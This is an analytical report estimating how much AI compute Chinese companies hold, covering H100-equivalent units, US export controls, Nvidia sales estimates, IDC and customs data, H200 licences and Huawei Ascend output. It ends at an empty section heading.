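# How much AI compute Chinese companies have, and how it is divided among them

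## What is being counted, and in what unit

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the ones in use. Chinese companies have bought AI chips in large numbers since about 2020, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted which ones they may buy. The number they now have helps show whether those restrictions work and how far Chinese AI developers can go. Neither the Chinese government nor the companies publish a count for each firm, so everything known about how the chips are divided, and much of what is known about the national total, comes from estimates.

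The estimates for the whole country differ by more than a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research institute that compiles data on AI, puts the Chinese-owned share of the world's AI computing power ("compute", in the field's shorthand) at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the institute's index page on the subject, carries a different figure from October 2026: about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China. And ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrives at about an eighth. (The article divides 2.8 million units by 20 million, which is strictly nearer a seventh.)

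Most of that spread comes from counting different things. The 5% figure leaves out chips smuggled into China and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, while ChinaTalk counts both. Under the median estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's compute, and adding them would raise the 5% to about 8%.

### The companies

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and runs the chatbot Doubao. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, has China's largest cloud business and develops the Qwen models. Caixin Global (2025) placed these two at the front of the contest among China's internet giants. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, and also trains models. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them was among the ten most used in mid-July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between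 models. Baidu, the search company, trains the Ernie models and designs its own AI chips, called Kunlun. Companies like these, which run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers, are usually called hyperscalers.

The telecoms equipment maker Huawei designs Ascend, the main Chinese family of AI chips. It also operates a cloud, so it both supplies the other companies and competes with them.

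The start-ups do little besides build models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models. Moonshot makes the Kimi models and counts Alibaba among its investors. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models and sells mainly to Chinese businesses. MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer apps. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that 73% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue came from outside China, compared with 9.8% for Z.ai. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026). The listings make their compute easier to estimate because listed companies have to publish accounts, which DeepSeek does not have to do.

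### Owned or used, in China or abroad

The owner of a chip is often not its user. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI attributes them to the cloud company. By that rule, OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they depend on, and the same is true of any Chinese start-up that rents. According to Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money*, Alibaba's cloud sells access to GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models as well as its own Qwen. The same chip in an Alibaba data centre may therefore run Qwen at one time and a competitor's model at another. Adding the compute Alibaba owns to the compute its customers use would count that chip twice.

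Companies also do not use all their chips to develop models. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, but Epoch AI guesses that their model laboratories each use only about half of their parent company's share. Cloud customers and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or advertisement) use much of the rest. ByteDance also divides its compute between a model laboratory and one of the world's largest video recommenders, so its researchers can use less than the company's total, perhaps much less.

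Some counts of Chinese compute go by who owns the chips, and others by where the chips are. The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers companies based in mainland China, wherever their chips are, although most of those chips are probably in China too. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate instead covers chips physically moved into the country, and leaves out those that Chinese customers use over the network. For years US law made the same distinction. A data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor could hold Nvidia's best chips "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", as the investor Stephen Wu put it in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. Counts by owner and counts by location both miss such chips, because they belong to a Malaysian or Singaporean company and are in Malaysia, even though a Chinese company uses them.

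### Bought or running, AI chips or all chips

Most totals count all the chips bought to date, not the chips in use. Epoch AI bases its estimates mainly on the revenue that chip vendors record when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The server must then reach its buyer, and installing a cluster can take weeks or months more. A chip bought in 2021 still counts toward a cumulative total today, even if it has failed or sits in a warehouse.

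Counting only known installations, by contrast, understates the total. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters up to July 2025, plotted only verified Chinese systems and labelled the result a lower bound because so little information about Chinese data centres is public. The amount of compute in working order should lie between the results of the two methods.

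Figures for chips in general are useless for measuring AI compute. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued on a podcast in 2026 that China already has the compute it needs because it makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replied that this share includes the controllers in washing machines and car engines, which are no use for language models. Spending and electricity figures also need some caution, though less, because a company's server budget also pays for ordinary processors and storage.

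### Four routes, and the rules that shaped them

Compute reaches Chinese companies by legal import, by production in China, by smuggling and by rental abroad. The three national shares differ in which of these they cover:

| Estimate | Legal imports | Made in China | Smuggled | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: just over 5%, end of 2025 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Epoch AI: about 10%, compute added since 2022 | yes | yes | as far as customs records show them | no |
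| ChinaTalk: about an eighth, April 2026 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

US export controls decided which models arrived by which route, and when. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes them. The dates that matter most, drawn largely from Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* and from ChinaTalk, are these:

- **October 2022:** BIS restricts chips that exceed set limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of links between chips. This stops sales of Nvidia's A100. Nvidia answers with the A800 and H800, which have slower links.
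- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the limits, which catches the A800 and H800, and extends the controls to the overseas arms of Chinese companies. Nvidia designs the much slower H20.
- **April 2025:** The US government requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop.
- **January 2026:** BIS begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case.
- **November 2026:** A new rule reaches data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

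The Chinese stock therefore includes A100s from before the first rule, A800s and H800s from the year after it, and H20s from 2024 and early 2025. Since Nvidia sold the A800, H800 and H20 almost entirely to Chinese customers, Epoch AI can infer Chinese purchases from the revenue that Nvidia reported for those models. It cannot do this for A100s, which Nvidia sold worldwide. Epoch AI found no evidence of large sales of Huawei's chips outside China, so it assigns them to Chinese customers as a single group, and its data do not show which company holds them.

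### The H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips means little because there are so many different chip models. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. It is based on how many arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second.

A chip's speed in operations per second depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses to store each value. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to multiply, and on most AI chips halving the length roughly doubles the speed. The H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second (one petaflop) on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. An exaflop is 1,000 petaflops, or about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 500 at 8-bit. A total in exaflops that doesn't state the precision can therefore be off by a factor of two even if the chips are counted correctly. The Federal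 Reserve staff state cluster sizes in 16-bit operations, so 100 exaflops in their figures means roughly 100,000 H100s.

Epoch AI fixes the precision at 8 bits and uses the "dense" rate, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. (Chip makers often advertise a "sparse" rate, twice as high, that assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros.) The formula is:

*H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)*

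For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI puts the 16-bit rate in the numerator. Applied to the chips that matter most in China, with rates in trillions of 8-bit operations per second from the makers' specifications, it gives:

| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 624 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,979 | 1 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 0.15 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 |

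Converting chip counts to H100e greatly changes the comparison between chip types. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s and 116,000 H800s, a ratio of thirteen to one. In H100e, the H20s come to 224,000 and the H800s to 116,000, a ratio of less than two to one. A headline figure of a million chips is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which chips were counted.

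Even specialists sometimes mix up figures for different numerical precisions. ChinaTalk's reply to Huang lists the B200, a chip of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at roughly 10 petaflops of dense 8-bit arithmetic. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from a chip research firm, gives 9 petaflops at 4 bits, which implies about 4.5 at 8 bits. The lower figure fits ChinaTalk's own count, in which a B200 equals about 2.5 H100s. The 10 petaflops is almost certainly a 4-bit or sparse figure mislabeled as dense 8-bit.

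### What the unit hides

H100e measures only peak arithmetic performance. An H800 counts as 1 H100e even though Nvidia slowed its links to other chips, and those links matter when thousands of chips train one model together. An H200 also counts as 1 because its peak arithmetic performance is the same as the H100's, but SemiAnalysis lists it with 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. It also lists the H200's memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can read memory) as 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

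Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor must read the model's parameters and its stored data about the conversation so far. The arithmetic on each value is light, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. An H100 can read through a 70-gigabyte model at most 48 times a second, regardless of how fast it does arithmetic.

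The H20 has far more memory bandwidth than its score of 0.15 H100e would imply. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to satisfy the 2023 rule but left it with about 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. It could read the same 70 gigabytes 57 times a second. Per H100e, it has about eight times the bandwidth of the H100. ChinaTalk calls it arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving models. That seems right when the model is writing its answer, but less so when the chip is first processing a long prompt and arithmetic is again the limit. For training, where arithmetic and links between chips matter most, 0.15 is a fairer description. A Chinese company with 100,000 H20s therefore has the equivalent of 15,000 H100s for training and conceivably more than 100,000 for writing answers.

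The unit also leaves out software. Even well-tuned workloads commonly reach only a third to a half of a chip's peak rate, and Epoch AI warns that the rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their real-world performance. ChinaTalk ranks the Ascend 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although the 910C's rated 16-bit speed is about five times the H20's. Either the ranking is wrong or much of the 910C's speed goes unused. Epoch AI found that Chinese labs' job postings show them still relying on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives, which gives some support to the second explanation.

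Epoch AI has since proposed a second measure. *Inference Performance Index* (Li 2026) compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The index, which the Russian technology site iXBT details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones, a typical load for AI agents on long tasks. By this measure, one GB300, a late Blackwell model, equals eight H200s, compared with about 2.5 in 8-bit arithmetic. The index is a calculation, not a benchmark, and when Epoch AI checked it against Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput.

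The choice of unit affects the Chinese share. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of work in mid-2026 but only 50% of its 8-bit arithmetic. Washington bars their export to China, as Prothom Alo's *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* reports. The chips that Chinese companies legally own would therefore probably be a smaller share of the world total measured by the index than in H100e. Any Blackwells they smuggle in or rent abroad would count for more.

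## Legal imports: company accounts, shipment surveys and customs records

Legal imports are the best documented of the four routes because the sellers are publicly traded American companies. Nvidia and AMD publish accounts every quarter, and dividing revenue by price gives a rough count of chips. Market researchers also survey shipments, and customs officers record goods at the border. The three sources don't fully agree.

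### From revenue to chips

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) sets out the method behind Epoch AI's sales figures. Epoch starts with the compute revenue of Nvidia's data centre division, which Nvidia reports separately from networking. It takes off a few percent for software and cloud services and splits the rest among chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips sold, and multiplies that number by the model's rating to get H100e.

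The H20 is the easiest case because nearly every buyer was Chinese. Nvidia took $102.3 billion in compute revenue in the year to January 2025. China accounted for about 13% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and You and colleagues assume that the H20 made up the same share of compute revenue, or about $13.3 billion. They also assume that an H20 cost between $10,000 and $15,000 that year, and their central price of $12,200 implies sales of about 1.09 million chips. In the following quarter, the last before the US government stopped sales, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, which is another 400,000 chips at a slightly lower price of $11,400. The total of 1.49 million almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's tally because ChinaTalk took its number from Epoch AI's data.

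The assumed price is the weak point of this estimate. If every H20 had sold at the top of the price range, the same revenue would correspond to only 1.24 million chips, and at the bottom it would correspond to 1.79 million. To account for this, You and colleagues run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input at random from its range many times and records the total each time. Their estimate is the median of those totals, and the 90% interval covers the middle 90% of them. They also cite a February 2025 Reuters report in which analysts put 2024 H20 shipments at about 1 million. That is close to their estimate, though the analysts probably worked from similar prices.

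A better test of the method as a whole is to compare its estimates with Nvidia's own sales figures. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so it is about 7% too high on the first and 15% too low on the second. The Hopper match is weaker evidence than it looks, because You and colleagues raised their price assumptions to bring the count back down after a bug fix pushed it above Huang's number. Huang's totals excluded China, so the China-only models have not been tested this way.

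Nvidia has never published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, as far as Epoch AI knows. You et al. therefore start from China's share of Nvidia's data centre sales while the two chips were legal, 19%, and divide that revenue between them. The division is partly guesswork, but errors in it affect the estimate of total computing power less than the chip count. If an A800 cost $12,000 and an H800 $30,000, moving $1 billion of revenue from the H800 to the A800 would add about 50,000 chips but remove only about 7,000 H100e, because at those prices the two chips provided nearly the same computing power per dollar.

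The A100s are the least certain part of the count. Nvidia sold them worldwide, and Epoch AI assumes that Chinese customers bought between 10% and 20% of those sold before the October 2022 rule.

### The tally by model

ChinaTalk's tally of April 2026 comes to about 463,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000:

| Chip | Legal sales to China | Units | H100e | Share of units | Share of H100e |
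|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 10% | 13% |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 | 6% | 8% |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 | 6% | 25% |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 76% | 48% |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | various | 35,500 | 22,000 | 2% | 5% |
| Total | | 1,966,000 | 463,000 | | |

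H20s make up three quarters of the units but slightly less than half of the compute. H800s, which Nvidia sold for only about a year, make up 6% of the units but provide a quarter of the compute. Together, the nearly two million chips account for about 2.3% of the world's 20 million H100e.

Epoch AI's own median for official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is lower, at 400,000 H100e, probably mostly because the two totals cover different things. The 400,000 leaves out AMD's chips, which account for 22,000 of the difference. The other 41,000 or so would match about 130,000 A100s that Chinese companies bought in 2020 and 2021, before Epoch AI's data begin. If so, the two totals otherwise agree, but because they share a source, this doesn't independently confirm either one.

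The AMD row is questionable because ChinaTalk rates the MI308X at 0.66 H100e, about twice the A800, although AMD designed it to satisfy a rule that the A800 failed. If the MI308X were about as fast as the H20, AMD's contribution would fall from 22,000 H100e to about 5,000. You et al. were also not sure that AMD ever shipped the chip in volume. Neither possibility would change the national total much.

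Age matters more because Nvidia chips typically last three to six years, according to You et al., and every A100 in the tally is now at least four years old.

### IDC's survey

The market research firm IDC counts AI accelerators shipped in China whoever made them. The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, carried Reuters' account of the survey for January to June 2026. IDC published unit numbers for the two largest suppliers and percentages for the next four, from which the other units below follow:

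| Maker | Units, first half of 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba's chip unit) | about 141,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu's chip unit) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| Others | about 377,000 | 19% |
| Total | 2,008,000 | |

Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000. By IDC's count, shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose chips that Nvidia sells, fell 26% to 991,000. Shipments of other accelerators, which include chips built for narrower tasks such as running trained models, rose nearly 80% to 1.016 million.

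These figures are slightly inconsistent. According to IDC, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon made 95% of the non-GPU chips, which would be about 965,000 chips. But their shares of the whole market add up to only about 893,000, or at most about 924,000 if every percentage was rounded down. This is a reason not to rely on the second digit of any figure in the table.

Nvidia's 34% is a share of units, and its share of compute could be far lower or far higher. If all 678,000 of its chips were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100e. If they were all B200s, at about 2.5 H100e each, they would equal 1.7 million. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal 286,000 H100e at the rating of its Ascend 950DT, or about 450,000 at the rating that You and colleagues assume for the 910C. So Huawei may have supplied several times as much compute as Nvidia in those six months, or a fraction of it. If only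 about one in nine of Nvidia's chips was a B200 and the rest were H20s, Nvidia would match Huawei at the 950DT's rating.

Sources also differ in what they count as a chip. In his 2025 announcement, Huang gave a figure of 6 million Blackwells, but he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so Epoch AI halved the number.

### Where did 678,000 Nvidia chips come from?

Nvidia had almost nothing to sell to China legally in the first half of 2026. US officials had stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that no H200 had reached a Chinese buyer by May, and that in July a Commerce Department official said there had been very few shipments. Yet IDC counted more than half a million Nvidia accelerators. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it included, or whether it counted smuggled B200s and B300s.

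Smuggling can explain part of the 678,000, but probably not most of it. If all 678,000 were smuggled B200s, China would have received 1.7 million H100e of smuggled chips in six months. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, so the monthly flow would have had to grow about tenfold.

Chinese server makers may also have stocked up on H20s while they still could. If IDC counts a chip when the finished server is delivered, some of those purchases would appear in its figures a year or more late.

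The year-earlier figure points to a third explanation. A fall of 44% to 678,000 implies that IDC counted about 1.2 million Nvidia chips in the first half of 2025. Nvidia's revenue accounts for only about 400,000 H20s from February to April of that year, and January adds perhaps 90,000 at the previous year's average rate. IDC therefore counted some 700,000 Nvidia chips beyond those H20 sales, at a time when the H20 had only just gone off the market.

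The simplest explanation is that IDC defines AI accelerators more broadly. You et al. track only Nvidia's flagship AI chips and count lower-grade data centre processors, such as the L40, as zero. If IDC counts those too, its totals will be much larger in units but only somewhat larger in compute. This is a guess, and all three explanations could be true at once. Without a list of products, nobody can convert the 678,000 into H100e, and adding it to ChinaTalk's tally would risk counting some H20s twice. The survey is more useful for the Chinese makers, which have fewer products and whose growth it tracks from year to year.

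### Customs records

A third approach is Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, which Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz published in October 2026. They combine customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips end up. The 10% share for China comes from their estimate, which puts the US share of the compute added since 2022 at 72%.

The compute a country gains is roughly what it imports plus what it makes, minus what it re-exports. Customs records list the value of goods under standard product codes, which are too broad to identify AI chips. *AI compute supply chain*, from World Trade Atlas, a site that groups trade data by industry, says the codes it uses cover all processors, memory and computer assemblies, and cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Most AI chips also travel inside servers, so the value at the border includes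 the ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and casing around them. Counting the chips therefore requires estimating what part of each shipment's value was AI chips and which models they were. The revenue method has the same price problem, but with better information about the product mix.

Re-exports add a second difficulty. A server can pass through a distributor in one country on its way from the factory to a buyer in another, and the estimate will be wrong if officials in any of the countries involved fail to record it. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst would therefore place about $3 billion of servers in either Malaysia or China, depending on which country's records they used.

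The customs figure is about twice the 5% that Epoch AI gets from company accounts, partly because import records can include some chips missing from Nvidia's reported China sales. A chip exported in violation of American law may still pass openly through Chinese customs. The two figures also cover different periods, since the 5% stops at the end of 2025.

Customs records also miss the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore ranked third in the world for purchases of foreign AI chips relative to GDP, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. He thinks these Southeast Asian countries "basically displaced China", taking the demand that used to go there.

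### The H200

ChinaTalk's tally leaves out the H200 because no orders had been confirmed by April 2026. H200 imports could change the total quickly, since one H200 counts for as much in H100e as nearly seven H20s.

President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS's rule followed on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to US customers, and they may not use production capacity that American buyers need. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country on their way to China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would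 give Chinese AI developers about four times the computing power that China could manufacture during the year.

BIS approved close to that number within months. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records, which BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals came between December 2025 and May 2026 and cover AMD's comparable MI325X as well as the H200. At one H100e each, the approved chips would amount to nearly twice ChinaTalk's entire tally.

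An export licence does not mean that a sale took place. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that records for several of the largest licences, including those for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, mark the orders as "not shipped". Part of the reason is that China's government, which has been promoting domestic chips, requires companies to seek approval before they import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Reuters, as relayed by Financial Express, found about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

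Sales picked up in the autumn. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but did not say how much of that was H200s. If all of it was, the price range that You and colleagues use for Hoppers in 2025, $22,000 to $30,000, implies between 80,000 and 110,000 chips, or fewer if Nvidia charged extra to cover the tariff. These sales made up only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, but they gave the buyers a substantial amount of compute. By comparison, the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter before the 2025 halt came to only about 60,000 H100e.

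The stock in Hong Kong is harder to reconcile with these accounts. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would be worth $15 billion, more than six times the $2.4 billion worth that Nvidia sold in the quarter. Shipments were still very few in July, so Nvidia cannot have booked most of those chips as sales by October. They may be inventory that no Chinese customer has yet paid for, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. Some of the chips Nvidia sold may also be in Hong Kong, in which case fewer than 80,000 have reached mainland data centres.

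Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that "we are no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", and gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China and that the Trump administration did not agree. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter to January 2027 assumes no data centre compute revenue from China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). AMD said that it complies with US export control laws, according to Outlook India.

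Based on Nvidia's October quarter, the H200 has added at most about 110,000 H100e to the 463,000 in the tally as of early December 2026, and perhaps much less inside mainland China. If Beijing let in all 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, the legal total would more than double.

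## Chips made in China: estimates from wafers, memory and packaging

Huawei designs most of the AI compute that originates in China, and it does not say how many chips it sells. IDC's survey gives a number of units without naming the models, so analysts also work from the other end and count what goes into the chips. A packaging company builds an AI chip by mounting one or more processor dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the processor with data. The number of chips a company can finish depends on whichever part is scarcer:

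*finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)*

The packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. Huawei's main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. With 10 million good dies but only 800,000 stacks, Huawei could build at most 100,000 of these chips.

### Processor dies

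SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces dies for Huawei on a 7-nanometre-class process, the class TSMC of Taiwan used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020. A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 80 of the 910C's dies, which measure roughly 665 square millimetres each. Many of them fail. Defects land more or less at random on the wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one, so the working share falls exponentially with area:

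*yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)*

In a September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of a phone processor's 137-square-millimetre dies work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. By the same formula, about 18% of the 910C's dies would work, and about 35% of the dies in Huawei's newer Ascend 950, which are only about 400 square millimetres. A wafer would then supply enough good dies for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Each 950 is rated at about 0.5 H100e, against 0.79 for a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs.

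This may be why Huawei's 2026 chip has weaker specifications than its 2025 one. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Chris McGuire suggested that the decline might be a sign that Chinese factories were struggling to make powerful chips in volume. Epoch gives much the same explanation, that Huawei shrank the dies to get more working ones.

Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows the real yields. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reports the bank Mizuho's estimate of around 30% for the 910C. At 30%, a wafer would supply 24 good dies. SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, of which Huawei would need at most 20,000. At that yield, 20,000 wafers a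 month would supply 5.8 million good dies a year, enough for 2.9 million 910Cs. No estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 or 2026 is that high, because Huawei has had far less memory than that many chips would need.

### Memory, and a worked example

The HBM in the world's leading AI chips comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Journalists had reported the plan months earlier, and Chinese buyers stocked up. According to Patel and colleagues, they received 13 million stacks in total, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, which supplied 7 million in the month between announcement and enforcement.

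Dividing 13 million by eight gives about 1.6 million 910Cs, which is the figure that SemiAnalysis published. That is a ceiling, since some assemblies fail and Huawei did not get every stack. Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million, assumes that Huawei got 80% of them and that 80% of assemblies work, and subtracts what Huawei had already used:

| Step | Memory stacks |
|---|---|
| Chinese stockpile from before the controls | 13.0 million |
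| Huawei's 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs (four stacks each, plus losses) | −1.5 million |
| Used in about 610,000 Ascend 910Cs (eight stacks each, plus losses) | −6.1 million |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |

At eight stacks per chip and a 20% loss in packaging, those 2.8 million stacks would make 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile and to the packaging yield because it is the remainder after a large subtraction. If Huawei got 70% of the stockpile, the remaining stacks would make only 150,000 chips, and at 90% they would make 410,000. Changing the packaging yield by ten points in either direction has almost the same effect.

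Epoch then adds smuggled memory. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, publish their revenue every month, and analysts suspect that sudden jumps came from HBM bound for China. Patel and colleagues report that the companies supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. According to Notebookcheck, a technology news site, the buyers de-soldered the memory from packages loosely assembled for that purpose. Epoch assumes that the excess revenue came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte and that Huawei got 80% of that memory. It estimates that the memory that arrived in 2025 left enough in the stockpile for about 150,000 more chips, which raises its 2026 figure for the 910C from 280,000 to 430,000. Epoch calls this part of its estimate highly speculative. After exposing the scheme, SemiAnalysis believed that this channel had closed by September 2025, though others could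 have stayed open.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e. It adds up four groups of chips, each with its own source of memory. Applying the chips' ratings to each group gives the H100e column:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower non-HBM type, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
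| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

By the same estimate, Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, in the year. Huawei's output in H100e is therefore under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals.

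The 950PR and 950DT share the same processor dies. Huawei designed the PR for processing prompts, the stage of inference less affected by slower memory. Epoch infers that the PR has no HBM because its bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's, and because a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already producing plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower type of memory, when the PR went into mass production in early 2026.

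Half of Epoch's 1.5 million units come from a shipping plan for 750,000 that Tom's Hardware reported, rather than from a calculation of inputs. Epoch notes that its total closely matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the match is weaker evidence if both reports are based on Huawei's own targets. IDC's count is a better check. IDC counted 572,000 chips shipped by Huawei in the first half, so Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second to reach 1.5 million. That is possible given its growth, but the 950DT was due only in the fourth quarter, and a delay into 2027 would reduce the 2026 compute total by up to 160,000 H100e.

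The H100e total also depends on how the chips are compared. The 910C does not natively support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed, which gives 0.79. Dividing it by the H100's 8-bit speed would give 0.39, a fairer figure for a model that runs in 8-bit floating point. The 910Cs would then count as 170,000 H100e and Huawei's whole output as about 710,000. By memory bandwidth, the 1.5 million chips equal about 1.15 million H100s. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C did about 60% of the work of an H100 in practice.

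### Why the estimates disagree

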